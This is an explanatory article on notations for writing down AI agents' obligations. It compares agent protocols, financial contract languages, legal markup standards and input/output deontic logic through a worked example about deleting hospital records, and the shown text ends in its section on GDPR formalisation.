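# Portable languages for stating the obligations of AI systems

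## What is a portable obligation language, and why would AI systems need one?

A portable obligation language is a standard notation for writing down what one party must do for another. Its meaning is published, so that computer systems and institutions that had no part in writing a text can interpret it and reach the same result. Such a language matters most for AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to take actions, such as sending files or placing orders, on behalf of a person or an organisation. When the agents of two organisations deal with each other, each side takes on duties that often outlast the exchange of messages. No such notation is in general use for AI systems, but partial ones exist. Some are much older than AI agents, and researchers published several new proposals in 2025 and 2026.

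### The parts of an obligation

An obligation, or duty, is a statement that a named party must do something, usually under a condition and by a deadline. A permission is a statement that a party may do something, and a prohibition is a statement that it must not. The party that must perform is the duty-holder, and the party it owes performance to is the counterparty. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies these notions, can define permission and prohibition in terms of obligation. A prohibition on an act is an obligation not to do it, and a permission is the absence of such a prohibition.

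Suppose a hospital's agent sends 1,200 patient records to another firm's analysis agent on day 0. The receiving agent may analyse the records, but it must delete them before day 30 and must not send them outside the European Union. If it misses the deletion deadline, it must notify the hospital within 24 hours. The hospital's agent needs these terms to know when to expect the deletion, and the firm's agent needs them to plan for it. An outside auditor who had no part in the drafting must also work from them, perhaps a year later.

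The terms name the receiving agent, but the legal duty falls on the firm behind it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that an AI agent is not generally a legal person that must answer for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may remain liable.

A usable obligation has seven parts. Laying the hospital's terms out by part shows what the drafters settled and what they left open.

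| Part | Analyse (permission) | Delete (obligation) | Send abroad (prohibition) | Notify (obligation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The firm | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| To whom | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital |
| Act | Analyse | Delete | Send outside the EU | Notify |
| Object | The 1,200 records | The 1,200 records | The 1,200 records | The missed deletion |
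| Condition | Receipt on day 0 | Receipt on day 0 | Receipt on day 0 | Failure to delete in time |
| Deadline | None | Before day 30 | None | 24 hours after the missed deadline |
| Consequence of breach | Not applicable | Duty to notify | Not stated | Not stated |

The two "not stated" cells mark gaps in the terms. A firm that sends the records to another continent has broken the terms, but the terms set no consequence for it. A reader of the original paragraph could easily miss this.

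Other lists divide an obligation into slightly different parts. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which studies promises that AI agents make to users and cannot keep, draws on older research into multi-agent systems and writes a commitment as a tuple ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. Debtor x owes creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ frees the debtor. For the deletion clause, x is the firm, y the hospital, φ the receipt of the records, α their deletion, and δ the period from day 0 to day 30. The tuple has no slot for the consequence of breach, but it has one for release, which the hospital's terms lack. The hospital may need a release if, for example, a patient sues on day 20 and it wants the firm to keep the records as evidence.

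The party who owes a duty can also change while the duty is in force. In *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026), an agent can formally delegate its obligations but not its intent. For example, a hospital can pass the duty to decide on a patient's enrolment from one physician to another as staffing changes. *Empty Commitments* adds a limit from the older research, that one agent cannot directly commit another. So if the analysis firm wants a subcontractor to do the deleting, the notation has to record that the subcontractor accepted the duty and whether the firm still owes it too.

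A policy can easily state part of an obligation where software won't find it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example duty to notify the US authorities of large payments. The actor, the action and the party owed each have a field, but the 15-day deadline is in a free-text comment. The paper's design tracks deadlines in a separate component. That may be good enough inside one organisation, but a second organisation that received only the policy file would have to read the English comment to learn when the report was due.

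### Four levels of agreement

The hospital's agent, the firm's agent and the auditor can all have the same file and agree at one level but disagree at the next.

The lowest level is parsing, where each reader's software splits the file into the same fields. Engineers know how to achieve this with a published schema. They still have to choose a notation, but they can draw on much experience with older languages for contracts and statutes. Parsing alone does little to ensure that readers agree on what the fields commit anyone to. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, built a coordination layer for business agents on the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. A schema there fixes the fields of an "acceptance", but whether an acceptance creates a commercial commitment still depends on the application.

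The level above parsing is reference, where the words pick out the same things for every reader. The firm may take "delete" to mean removing records from its working database, while the hospital means removing them from the backups too. They may also disagree about whether a table of averages calculated from the 1,200 records is a patient record. A shared vocabulary can settle some of these questions. Joshi and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which a "pediatric oncology record" is a kind of "health record", which is in turn a kind of protected health information, so a rule about protected health information covers pediatric oncology records without naming them. Open-textured terms such as "reasonable", which take judgement to apply, are also a difficulty at this level.

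Evaluators that share a vocabulary can still return different verdicts. An evaluator is a program that takes an obligation and an event log, the record of who did what and when, and returns a verdict such as "fulfilled" or "violated". Suppose the firm deletes the last record at 23:30 on day 29 by its own clock, when the hospital's clock, one time zone to the east, shows 00:30 on day 30. Two evaluators can both read the sentence correctly, yet one returns "fulfilled" and the other "violated" because they use different clocks. Or suppose the log has no entry about transfers abroad. An evaluator that makes the closed-world assumption, that anything not in the log did not happen, concludes that the firm kept the prohibition. A more cautious evaluator returns "unknown". The terms also don't specify whether the firm may train a model on the records, so the answer depends on the default rule for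 acts that the text does not mention.

A formal semantics defines mathematically which verdict follows from a given text and log, and is meant to remove this kind of disagreement. Problems of formal meaning, time and conflicting duties therefore arise at the level of verdicts. Much of the trouble with translating prose does too, because if two translators turn the same paragraph into the notation differently, evaluators will reach different verdicts even when they work correctly.

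The last level is acceptance by a court or regulator, which covers questions of legal force. Even if all three readers reach the same verdict, "violated", a judge may still ask whether the firm's agent had authority to accept the terms, or whether the formal text prevails over a signed prose contract. Checking falls between verdict and acceptance, because an evaluator takes the event log as given and a court doesn't have to.

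Eberhardt and Habiba describe a case in which these levels differ. An airline's agent seeks rooms for stranded passengers and gets a compliance check on a hotel's offer. The hotel then revises the offer, and the airline's agent accepts the revision. Every task has succeeded, yet nothing shows that the check covers the terms the airline accepted or that the hotel reserved the rooms. Eberhardt and Habiba warn that the two sides may interpret the resulting obligation differently even when they hold the same records.

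### Prompts, access rules and enforcement

Three existing tools resemble an obligation language but cannot replace one. The most familiar is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model before a conversation starts. The firm should probably put "delete the hospital's records before day 30" in its agent's system prompt, but that is only an instruction to its own software. The hospital cannot see the instruction, the firm can change it without telling anyone, and its meaning depends on how one particular model interprets it.

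Access-control rules are more precise. Languages such as Rego and Cedar let an organisation state which requests its systems will allow, and a rule in either could stop the firm's agent from opening a record after day 30. Joshi and colleagues observe that neither language has a native construct for an obligation, so a policy writer has to add a second rule that checks whether some earlier event took place, and chain the two by hand. This is awkward for the deletion duty, because an access-control engine acts when a request arrives, and a firm breaks the duty by making no request. Joshi and colleagues propose a richer policy system, AgenticRei, partly for this reason.

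An enforcement mechanism makes a party comply or blocks it from doing otherwise. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that instructions, policies and the terms of a deal are all text, and text cannot make an agent comply. The same is true of any obligation language. Their Proof-Carrying Contracts let a tool call run only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the call respects the agreed constraints. This mechanism needs a precise statement of what the parties agreed, and its designers concede that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms. Some duties also cannot be enforced by blocking an action. The system of Joshi and colleagues can record a duty with certainty when it permits an action, but it can only monitor the deadline and audit afterwards to determine whether the agent performed the duty. The written obligation matters more for those duties, because the auditor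 compares it with the log.

### What the agent protocols carry

Agents connect to other software and to each other mainly through two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. Both are mature enough for commercial use. MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the protocol's 28 July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Version 1.0 of A2A was frozen in March 2026, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

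MCP offers an application tools it can call, resources it can read and templates for prompts. The July revision made each request self-contained and tightened authorisation, but its list of changes includes nothing about duties between parties. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) does tell developers that a host application must not pass a user's data elsewhere without consent, which is close to the hospital's own prohibition. But this is guidance in English for developers, and the same page says that the protocol itself cannot enforce it. MCP messages have no field in which the hospital could state the rule for these 1,200 records. MCP can deliver a policy document for an agent to read, as *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) assumes, but the specification does not require anyone to sign the document.

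A2A is closer to the hospital's case because it covers work that passes between organisations. Ghumare reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card describes an agent and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with a state, a Message holds text, files or structured data, and an Artifact is the task's output. The hospital's agent can follow the task from "submitted" through "working" to "completed", but it can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plans.

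In the records example, if the firm's agent returns its analysis on day 2, the task reaches "completed". That state is terminal, so a further message to the same task produces an error. The firm still has 28 days to delete the records, but the protocol has already closed the only object that linked the two agents. "Completed" means only that the work is done, and A2A has no state to show whether the firm has met all its obligations.

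Several analyses from 2026 find that existing agent protocols do little to establish the parties' obligations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) finds that A2A does not cover the legal relationship between the two organisations whose agents are communicating. A task request carries a message and credentials but no reference to the terms under which the requesting agent acts, and the protocol cannot attach obligations to the legal person behind each agent. Eberhardt and Habiba note that using MCP or A2A does not determine commercial terms, organisational authority or how long anyone keeps the evidence. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), existing protocols deal overwhelmingly with how agents find each other, exchange messages and call tools.

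Most of these authors propose their own designs, so they have some interest in finding a gap. Blycha and colleagues, for example, propose AULA, a legal architecture for AI agents. Kang and Diponegoro (2026) attempted a more systematic comparison in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*. They checked five protocols, including MCP and A2A, for six features and found that none of the protocols included voting, the preservation of dissent or escalation to a human. The six features concern how groups of agents make decisions, so the result bears only indirectly on what one firm owes another. Kang and Diponegoro also assessed only what each specification encodes, not what developers could build on top of it.

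An A2A message can hold structured data, so the hospital could already send its terms as a file inside one. A2A also supports extensions for new kinds of data and new task states, although Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had used them for governance. But the firm's agent and the auditor would have to ask the hospital what the file meant. Two organisations can agree on a meaning privately, but 100 organisations form 4,950 possible pairs, and an auditor would have to learn each private format. A common standard would reduce that work but not eliminate it. Eberhardt and Habiba recall that earlier standards for business messages still left companies with the organisational work of connecting to their trading partners.

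No general standard fills this gap. The Agent Payments Protocol lets a user sign a mandate that an agent shows to payment services, but a mandate records a permission, not an obligation, and covers one kind of transaction. The Open Digital Rights Language, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, does define duties, but Joshi and colleagues object that it doesn't specify how to enforce them or manage them over their lifetime. In July 2026, participants on a W3C mailing list were still asking one another for a standard vocabulary. One of them, Roland Farkas (2026), who edits a specification of his own, expected several agent protocols to coexist and wanted descriptions that publishers could map onto any of them. This is one participant's view, but if he is right, an obligation written for only one of those protocols would not be very portable.

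## How have contracts been written so that machines can act on them?

Programmers wrote contracts for machines well before anyone wanted them for AI agents. Much of the early work was in finance, where banks already kept their deals in computers and both sides of a deal had to arrive at the same payment on the same day. Since the 1990s, people have built payment contracts from small standard parts, linked legal prose to data, written duties as formulas, and agreed on data models for a whole industry. The approaches that found commercial use mostly deal with financial trades, so it is unclear how well they would work for a duty like deleting patient records.

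### Building a payment contract from small parts

*Composing contracts* (Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward, 2000) proposed a library of about ten primitives for describing the many kinds of contract a bank trades. A primitive is either a tiny contract or an operation, called a combinator, that turns existing contracts into a larger one. A trader can describe a new product with the same primitives, so the bank's programmers don't need to write separate code for it.

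Suppose the firm also owes the hospital a fee of €5,000 on day 30. A programmer can build that contract from the hospital's side in four steps.

| Step | Contract | What the hospital gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `one EUR` | One euro, as soon as it takes up the contract |
| 2 | `truncate day30 (one EUR)` | The same, but it must take up the contract by day 30 |
| 3 | `get (truncate day30 (one EUR))` | One euro, on day 30 exactly |
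| 4 | `scaleK 5000 (get (truncate day30 (one EUR)))` | 5,000 euros, on day 30 exactly |

The combinator `truncate` sets the last day for taking up the contract, and `get` makes the hospital wait for that day. Joining two contracts with `and` gives the holder both, while `or` makes it choose one. `give` swaps the two sides of a contract, so if the finished contract is `fee`, `give fee` is the same deal from the firm's side.

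Peyton Jones and his co-authors also gave the language a formal semantics, which defines what each contract is worth. Write V(c) for the value of contract c to its holder. As long as the holder can still take up the contracts involved, the main rules are:

- V(give c) = −V(c)
- V(c and d) = V(c) + V(d)
- V(c or d) = the larger of V(c) and V(d)
- V(scaleK x c) = x × V(c)

The value of a large contract depends only on the values of its parts and on how the combinators join them, so the contract keeps its meaning when it moves to another system. A second bank can write its own software in a different programming language, and if it implements each primitive correctly, the software will handle every contract built from them, including products that do not exist yet. The two banks only have to compare ten definitions instead of thousands of products.

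The two banks may still disagree about what the hospital's fee is worth on day 0. A bank that assumes a yearly interest rate of 3% would value it at about €4,988, and one that assumes 5% would value it at about €4,980. But both will agree that €5,000 falls due on day 30, which is what matters for an obligation language.

Many banks now describe complex contracts in special-purpose languages. In *Marlowe*, Lamela Seijas and Thompson applied the same style to blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. Their definition of the language is itself a program, so a developer who is unsure what a contract means can run the definition to find out.

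Such a notation cannot express most of the hospital's terms. The original combinators describe who receives what and when, on the assumption that both sides perform. They have no verdict "violated", so there is no way to attach a duty to notify when the firm misses a deadline. A programmer could add a primitive called `delete`, but the semantics would then have to give it a value, and there is no agreed price for deleting 1,200 patient records.

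### Tying legal prose to data

Ian Grigg took the opposite approach and kept the contract in prose. He and Gary Howland developed the Ricardian contract for a payment system called Ricardo, which needed a way to describe bonds. *The Ricardian Contract* explains that a list of data fields would not work because a full description of a bond might need dozens or hundreds of fields, and many of them would contain legal text anyway. For example, some bonds let the holder sell the bond back if another company takes over the issuer, and lawyers and regulators keep changing what counts as a takeover.

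A Ricardian contract is therefore a single text file that people can read like a paper contract and programs can search for a few labelled values. Adapted to the hospital's terms, part of one might look like this:

```
[terms]
The Firm shall delete the Records before day 30. If it does
not, it shall notify the Hospital within 24 hours.

[data]
record_count = 1200
deletion_deadline = day 30
```

The party that offers the contract signs the file with a cryptographic key. Anyone can then compute the file's hash, a short number that a standard algorithm derives from the text. Changing even one character changes the hash. In Grigg's system, every payment record includes the hash of its contract. In the hospital's case, every entry in the firm's event log would include the contract's hash.

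This protects the weaker party against gradual changes to the terms, which Grigg calls "frog-boiling". If the hospital quietly changed day 30 to day 20, the new file would have a new hash, and the firm's existing records would still point to the old one. Grigg's version used the SHA-1 hash algorithm. The design does not depend on that choice, and a new system would need a stronger algorithm because researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

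Grigg reports that the form has been in use since 1996 and has supported about 20 financial instruments without failure. It also came up in a dispute that went before the Supreme Court of Anguilla and then to the American Arbitration Association. He says that referring to the contract resolved the claims quickly, but he calls this evidence anecdotal, and his own company was a party to the case.

Programs continued to read only a small part of the contract: the number of decimal places, the unit labels, and the titles of the issuer and the issue. Grigg had expected users to want more, but nobody asked for software that could read every field. He also left executable code out of the contract, partly because he didn't know how a court would treat it. In terms of the four levels of agreement, a matching hash establishes that the hospital, the firm and the auditor have the same file, but they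 can still disagree about what "delete" covers.

AI agents may already have used a Ricardian contract. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported in June 2026 that two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, claimed incorporated AI agents had negotiated and signed one. By the companies' account, the agents chose to trade a logo, agreed on a price and a single milestone, signed through an ordinary e-signature service and linked the signed document to a program on Shodai's system. ClawBank's founder said the deal was not a scripted demonstration. Both companies sell services for deals of this kind, and the contract they described was very simple.

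### Writing duties and powers as formulas

A hash leaves the prose as it is. Several other projects have tried to give software access to the duties themselves.

The Accord Project, which publishes open-source tools for legal contracts, stays closest to ordinary drafting. Its templates combine text, model and logic (Accord Project, *Smart Legal Contracts, Open Source*). In a clause on late delivery, the text is the usual legal wording with gaps for values such as the number of business days. The model defines what kind of value can fill each gap, so that software can treat "10" as a whole number and "Widgets" as a description. The logic is a program that calculates the consequences. Shadab (2018), in *Smart Legal Contracts*, shows a clause that charges 5 units of money for each week of delay, so a request reporting a two-week delay produces an obligation to pay 10 units.

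Shadab's example is in Ergo, a language made for contract logic. Its designers wanted every calculation to finish and the same inputs always to give the same result, which is close to what a portable language needs. In its documentation, the Accord Project now calls Ergo a legacy option and tells authors to write their logic in TypeScript, a general-purpose programming language. More developers know TypeScript, and the change suggests that the project valued this familiarity more than Ergo's guarantees. A TypeScript program can run forever or return different results on different days, so authors must now avoid those faults themselves.

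The template logic also runs in response to a request, so if the firm simply keeps the records, another program has to detect this on day 30 and call the clause. Because a template contains both prose and code, the parties have to settle which prevails if the two differ.

The contract language CL, by Cristian Prisacariu and Gerardo Schneider, does without prose. Prisacariu and Schneider, in *CL*, write an obligation as O_C(a), which means "do a, or else clause C applies". A prohibition has the same form with F in place of O, and a permission is P(a). Square brackets mean "after this action". The hospital's terms on deletion become:

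```
[receive] O_R(delete)      where R = O(notify)
```

In the contract language CL, a clause can state that after the firm receives the records, it must delete them, and if it doesn't, it must notify the hospital. The consequence of breach is part of the obligation, so a drafter can see at once if it is missing. CL is also provably decidable, meaning that a program can always determine in finite time whether a set of clauses contradicts itself. If the drafter had declared that deleting and archiving the records conflict, and two clauses required the firm to do both at the same time, a checker would report the problem before anyone signed.

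CL achieves this by leaving things out. Time advances in steps on a single shared clock, and obligations take effect immediately, so the formula above requires the firm to delete the records in the step after it receives them. To allow 30 days, the hospital would have to spell out the steps or add further operators. Prisacariu and Schneider (2011), in *A Dynamic Deontic Logic for Complex Contracts*, acknowledge that the single clock is a strong assumption in practice and that actions with durations or amounts, such as "deposit $100", would require an extension. The formula also has no place to name the duty-holder or the counterparty.

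Symboleo, which researchers at the University of Ottawa introduced in 2020, has both. Sharifi, Parvizimosaed and colleagues, in *Symboleo*, write an obligation as O(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), where the antecedent is the condition and the consequent is what the debtor must bring about. They also add powers. A power is a party's right to create, change, suspend or end duties, and it has the same four slots with the letter P, except that the party that holds the power comes first. Their worked example is a contract for the sale of meat. In the same style, the hospital's terms might read:

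```
SurvivingObls
  SO1: O(firm, hospital, true,
         happensBefore(deleted, deleted.dueDate));
  SO2: violates(SO1.instance) → O(firm, hospital, true,
         happensBefore(notified, notified.dueDate));
Powers
  P1:  happens(exported, _) → P(hospital, firm, true,
         terminates(self));
  P2:  happens(lawsuit, _) → P(hospital, firm, true,
         suspends(SO1.instance));
```

SO1 is the duty to delete the records. The word `true` means this duty has no further condition, since the contract only starts when the firm receives the records. Separate declarations tie `deleted` to the 1,200 records and set its due date at day 30. SO2 comes into existence only if the firm violates SO1, and it obliges the firm to notify the hospital within 24 hours.

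The two powers fill gaps in the original terms. P1 lets the hospital end the contract if the firm sends records abroad, and P2 lets it suspend the deletion duty if a patient sues. The hospital would need another power to resume the duty later. It would also need a new deadline, because the formula still refers to day 30.

Both duties are in a section for "surviving" obligations, which stay in force after the contract ends. In Symboleo, when a party uses a power to terminate a contract, all the ordinary obligations in force end with it. Suppose the firm sends records abroad on day 10 and the hospital responds by ending the contract. If the drafter had listed deletion as an ordinary obligation, the firm would no longer have to delete the records. A contract written in prose could easily leave unclear whether deletion survives, but in Symboleo the drafter has to choose.

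In Symboleo, each duty moves through states such as in effect, suspended, fulfilled and violated. Sharifi and colleagues define these changes with 27 axioms, each specifying the state a duty enters when a certain event occurs. This gives Symboleo the kind of formal semantics that a portable language requires, but they tested it on only one sample contract, using their own prototype. Parvizimosaed, Sharifi and colleagues later added subcontracting and the transfer of duties in *Specification and Analysis of Legal Contracts with Symboleo*. These additions would help if the firm hired someone else to do the deleting.

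Sharifi and colleagues say that the Accord Project's tools can express obligations but not powers, and that they are closer to a programming language than to a language one can analyse. They are comparing a rival with their own language, Symboleo, but the Accord Project's move to TypeScript strengthens the second point. Symboleo recognises only obligations and powers, so it cannot directly express the clause that the firm may analyse the records. CL can express this permission as P(analyse), but it cannot express powers. A language for the hospital's full terms would need both permissions and powers.

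In *Enterprise Design, Operations and Computing with AI Agents*, Milosevic and Dejanović describe a language for AI agents that covers more of these matters. It builds on an international standard for describing organisations, which represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions as tokens called "burdens", "permits" and "embargoes". An agent that holds a burden must either perform the act or get another agent to take the burden over. The person or company at the start of the chain remains accountable, so if the firm's agent passed the deletion to a subcontractor's agent, an auditor could follow the token back to the firm. Like Symboleo and CL, the language is a research design, and none of the three has the financial standards' record of commercial use.

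### One reading for a whole industry

A formal language can ensure that different programs interpret a formula the same way, but two firms may write different formulas for the same text. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body with more than 1,000 member institutions, has worked on this problem for the rules on reporting derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and regulators in many countries require firms to report their derivatives trades. Each firm used to interpret the rules and write its own reporting code, so two firms could report the same kind of trade differently.

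ISDA's solution has two layers. The Common Domain Model (CDM), which it develops with other industry bodies, is an open-source standard for representing financial products, trades and the events in a trade's life. Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR) builds on it. Working groups of firms agree on how to read each rule and then publish their reading as code that people can read and computers can run. In outline, one piece of that code does the following:

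```
Report field:  effective date
Source:        the provision that requires it
Input:         a trade in CDM form
Output:        the date on which the trade takes effect
```

Without shared code, one firm might report the day the parties signed and another the day interest starts to accrue. ISDA (2022) launched the first version of the shared code for amended rules of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and described it as a way to reduce such inconsistencies. The code now also covers reporting rules in the EU, the UK, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Canada and Hong Kong. Firms can run it themselves or use it as a benchmark, comparing its output with their existing system's and investigating any difference.

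Firms have adopted DRR slowly. ISDA (2025), in a report with the consultancy Capgemini, counted four firms using it three years after its launch: JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, Banque Pictet and the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation. Another 15 were running trials. The French bank Natixis CIB has since adopted it, according to Mondo Visione's *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA’s Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution* (2026). The London Stock Exchange Group has also built DRR into a trade-processing platform, as Mondo Visione reported in March 2026. At least one regulator, the Ontario Securities Commission, has been reviewing the code with ISDA, according to ISDA's *DRR InfoHub* (2023).

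The firms that ISDA and Capgemini interviewed reported good results. One bank said the official trade repository accepted 100% of its submissions under Singapore's rules when it went live, and another reported 98.2% under the EU's revised rules. Some put their cost savings at up to 50%. One firm reused 92% of its code when Canada's rules changed.

These figures come from interviews with adopters, in a report that ISDA published about its own product, and there was no comparison group. The acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure of whether firms read the rules correctly, because a repository accepts a report that has the right form and passes its checks, and a wrong date in the right format might pass. If the working group misread a rule, every user would make the same mistake. DRR probably makes firms more consistent, and the better evidence for this is that they run the same code.

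Each firm still had to do some of the interpretation itself. It had to write its own logic to determine eligibility, meaning whether a given rule applies to its company, product and country. In the hospital example, this would be like the parties agreeing on how to calculate the deletion deadline but each working out separately which records the duty covered. ISDA is now trying to automate more of the work. Mondo Visione's *ISDA Animation* (2026) describes AI agents, still in development, that would convert rule changes into DRR code and explain the choices behind it.

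### Do the duties of AI agents resemble the successes?

The approaches with a commercial record all handle standard products, such as interest-rate swaps, which look much the same from one bank to another. The parts that machines read are mostly numbers, dates and items from fixed lists, even in Grigg's contracts. Institutions also backed these approaches. ISDA had been operating since 1985, and its members already had a legal duty to file reports. The firms in its survey paid for DRR out of budgets they had to spend on regulatory changes anyway. There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions mattered most, but legal compulsion may have mattered as much as the quality of the notation.

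Some of what AI agents agree on fits this pattern well. A price, a delivery date or a number of hotel rooms is no harder to write down than the terms of a bond. The hospital's fee and the date in its deletion clause fit too. The word "delete" and the ban on sending records abroad do not, because the parties have to settle what counts as deleting and what counts as sending.

Terms that aren't numerical can also be standard. The European Commission publishes model clauses for contracts under which one organisation handles personal data for another, and many firms use them with few changes. A trade body for hospitals could agree on one reading of such a clause and publish that reading as code, much as ISDA does with reporting rules. This would be a narrower project than a general language for all obligations, and the precedents suggest it would be easier.

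It would still take a lot of work. The firms that ISDA interviewed took 12 to 21 months on average to put DRR into use, although adding another country's rules afterwards usually took less than three months. Banks can justify that work because they will file the reports for years, but two agents that deal with each other only once cannot, unless their owners have already adopted the same standard for other reasons.

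Banks also get feedback on their reports that the firm doesn't get on its deletions. When a bank files a report, the repository accepts or rejects it, so the bank learns of at least some mistakes quickly and can correct its code. If the firm's software implements "delete" incorrectly and leaves copies in a backup, the firm receives no such message. The hospital might find out only when someone inspects the firm's systems, and by then other firms could have been running the same faulty code for years.

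## How have laws been written so that machines can reason with them?

A law applies to many people, in situations its drafters may not have imagined, so laws tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes in a different document. Making such a text usable by software involves two separate jobs. The first is markup, which means labelling the parts of the text so that a program can find them. Official standards exist for this. The second is computing consequences, which means working out which duties or payments follow from the text in a particular case. There are several competing methods for doing this, and they can give different answers from the same file.

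### Marking up the text

Akoma Ntoso is a format for parliamentary, legislative and court documents, which the standards body OASIS approved in 2018. An editor takes the official text and wraps each part in a tag that names its role, such as "preamble", "clause" or "reference". OASIS's *Akoma Ntoso Version 1.0* (2018) provides almost 310 of these names. If a statute contained the hospital's ban on sending records abroad, the marked-up version might look roughly like this:

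```
<section>
  <num>4</num>
  <content>The firm shall not send the records
  outside the European Union.</content>
</section>
```

With these tags, a program can find section 4, link to it from other laws and show how it read on an earlier date. This is useful to parliaments because they often amend laws. Before the final approval, eight organisations, including the European Parliament and the Italian Senate, formally told OASIS that they had used the format. But the tags above don't mark section 4 as a prohibition.

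The *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0*, which OASIS approved in 2021, has tags for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, the duty-holder and the counterparty, the period in which a rule is in force, and the penalty. An editor can also record several readings of one provision, each with its author and jurisdiction, so the file could hold both the hospital's and the firm's reading of "delete". OASIS allowed for this because drafters often leave legal texts ambiguous on purpose.

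LegalRuleML still does not specify which duties follow from a set of facts. OASIS kept the format independent of any particular logic, so researchers who use different logics can store their rules in it. Wiles (2026) points out in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that neither standard defines which obligations and permissions a rule produces, or when. Two programs could therefore load the same LegalRuleML file without errors and give the firm different lists of duties.

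### Norms as pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000 in response to an old puzzle about commands. Ordinary logic only handles statements that are true or false, but a command such as "close the door" is neither.

The puzzle causes practical trouble. Suppose a programmer writes the hospital's prohibition as the statement "the firm does not send the records abroad", and the log then shows that the firm did send them. The program now contains a contradiction, from which anything follows in ordinary logic, so it could derive that the firm owes the hospital a million euros. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) makes the same point with a rule against killing.

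In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), which means that if a holds, x ought to hold, whether or not it does. The hospital's prohibition becomes (⊤, not send), where ⊤ stands for a condition that is always met. If the firm sends the records anyway, the logic still outputs a duty not to send them. A program can compare that duty with the log and report a breach.

A procedure called an output operator takes the norms and the facts and returns the duties in force. Steen describes four standard operators, which differ in whether they reason by cases and whether they chain norms together. An operator that reasons by cases returns a duty if either of two possible facts would create it, even when nobody knows which fact is true. Chaining means treating derived duties as if they were new facts.

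Suppose the firm works under three norms:

- (Dutch, delete): if a record belongs to a Dutch patient, the firm must delete it.
- (German, delete): if a record belongs to a German patient, the firm must delete it.
- (delete, certify): if the firm deletes a record, it must send a certificate of deletion.

In one situation the log shows that the patient is Dutch. In another, the log is damaged and shows only that the patient is Dutch or German.

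| Operator | Reasons by cases | Chains norms | Duties if "Dutch" | Duties if "Dutch or German" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| out₁ | No | No | Delete | None |
| out₂ | Yes | No | Delete | Delete |
| out₃ | No | Yes | Delete, certify | None |
| out₄ | Yes | Yes | Delete, certify | Delete, certify |

No two operators agree in both situations, even though the norms and the log are the same. Each operator has an exact mathematical definition, so a portable language could resolve the disagreement by naming one. It is less clear which one to name, and Parent and van der Torre, in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, treat the choice as a question to answer for each application.

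Steen built *rio*, one of the few programs that can reason with input/output logic. It supports eight operators and 16 further set-ups for norms that conflict. Most earlier work only checked whether a given duty was in force, whereas *rio* works out everything that is obligatory in a situation. Steen argues that an agent in a new situation needs the full list, because otherwise it has to guess which duties might apply and could miss an important one.

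### Exercise daily, eat plenty

A legal system needs some form of chaining. Parent and van der Torre give an example in *“Sing and Dance!” Input/Output Logics without Weakening*. Penal law may require officials to enter a serious theft on a person's criminal record, while administrative law may require a clean record for public office. Without chaining, a program cannot connect the theft with the bar on holding office.

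But plain chaining can produce duties that nobody intended. The philosopher John Broome imagines one norm that requires you to exercise hard every day, and another that requires you to eat heartily if you do. Chaining them gives different results depending on the method:

```
Norm 1:                (⊤, exercise)
Norm 2:                (exercise, eat heartily)

Plain chaining:        (⊤, eat heartily)
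Aggregative chaining:  (⊤, exercise and eat heartily)
```

The pair (a, x) means that x is obligatory when a is true. Plain chaining takes (a, x) and (a and x, y) and derives (a, y), which drops x. For example, suppose people have a duty to exercise, and those who exercise have a duty to eat heartily. Under plain chaining, even someone who spends the whole day on the sofa has a duty to eat heartily. In *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning* (2014), Parent and van der Torre derive (a, x and y) instead, so that person has a duty to exercise and eat heartily, but no separate duty to eat heartily.

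The same problem affects the certificates in the table above. Under out₃ and out₄, the duty to certify arises as soon as the firm has a duty to delete, whether or not it deletes anything. A firm that kept a record would still have to certify to the hospital that it had deleted the record. With aggregative chaining, the firm has a single duty to delete and certify, which it cannot partly perform by sending a false certificate.

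To make the repair work, Parent and van der Torre had to give up another rule, called weakening, under which a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever follows from it. "Exercise and eat heartily" implies "eat heartily", so weakening would bring back the unwanted duty. But without weakening, a single duty to "delete the records and the backups" no longer yields a duty to delete the backups, so a drafter who wants each duty to stand alone has to write two norms. A drafter who doesn't know which version of I/O logic an evaluator uses could easily get this wrong.

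### DAPRECO and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and it would apply to the hospital's records regardless of what the two agents agreed. Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues translated much of the GDPR into input/output logic in a knowledge base called DAPRECO, which they described in 2020. DAPRECO contains hundreds of rules, according to *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), and Wiles calls it the largest freely available collection of its kind.

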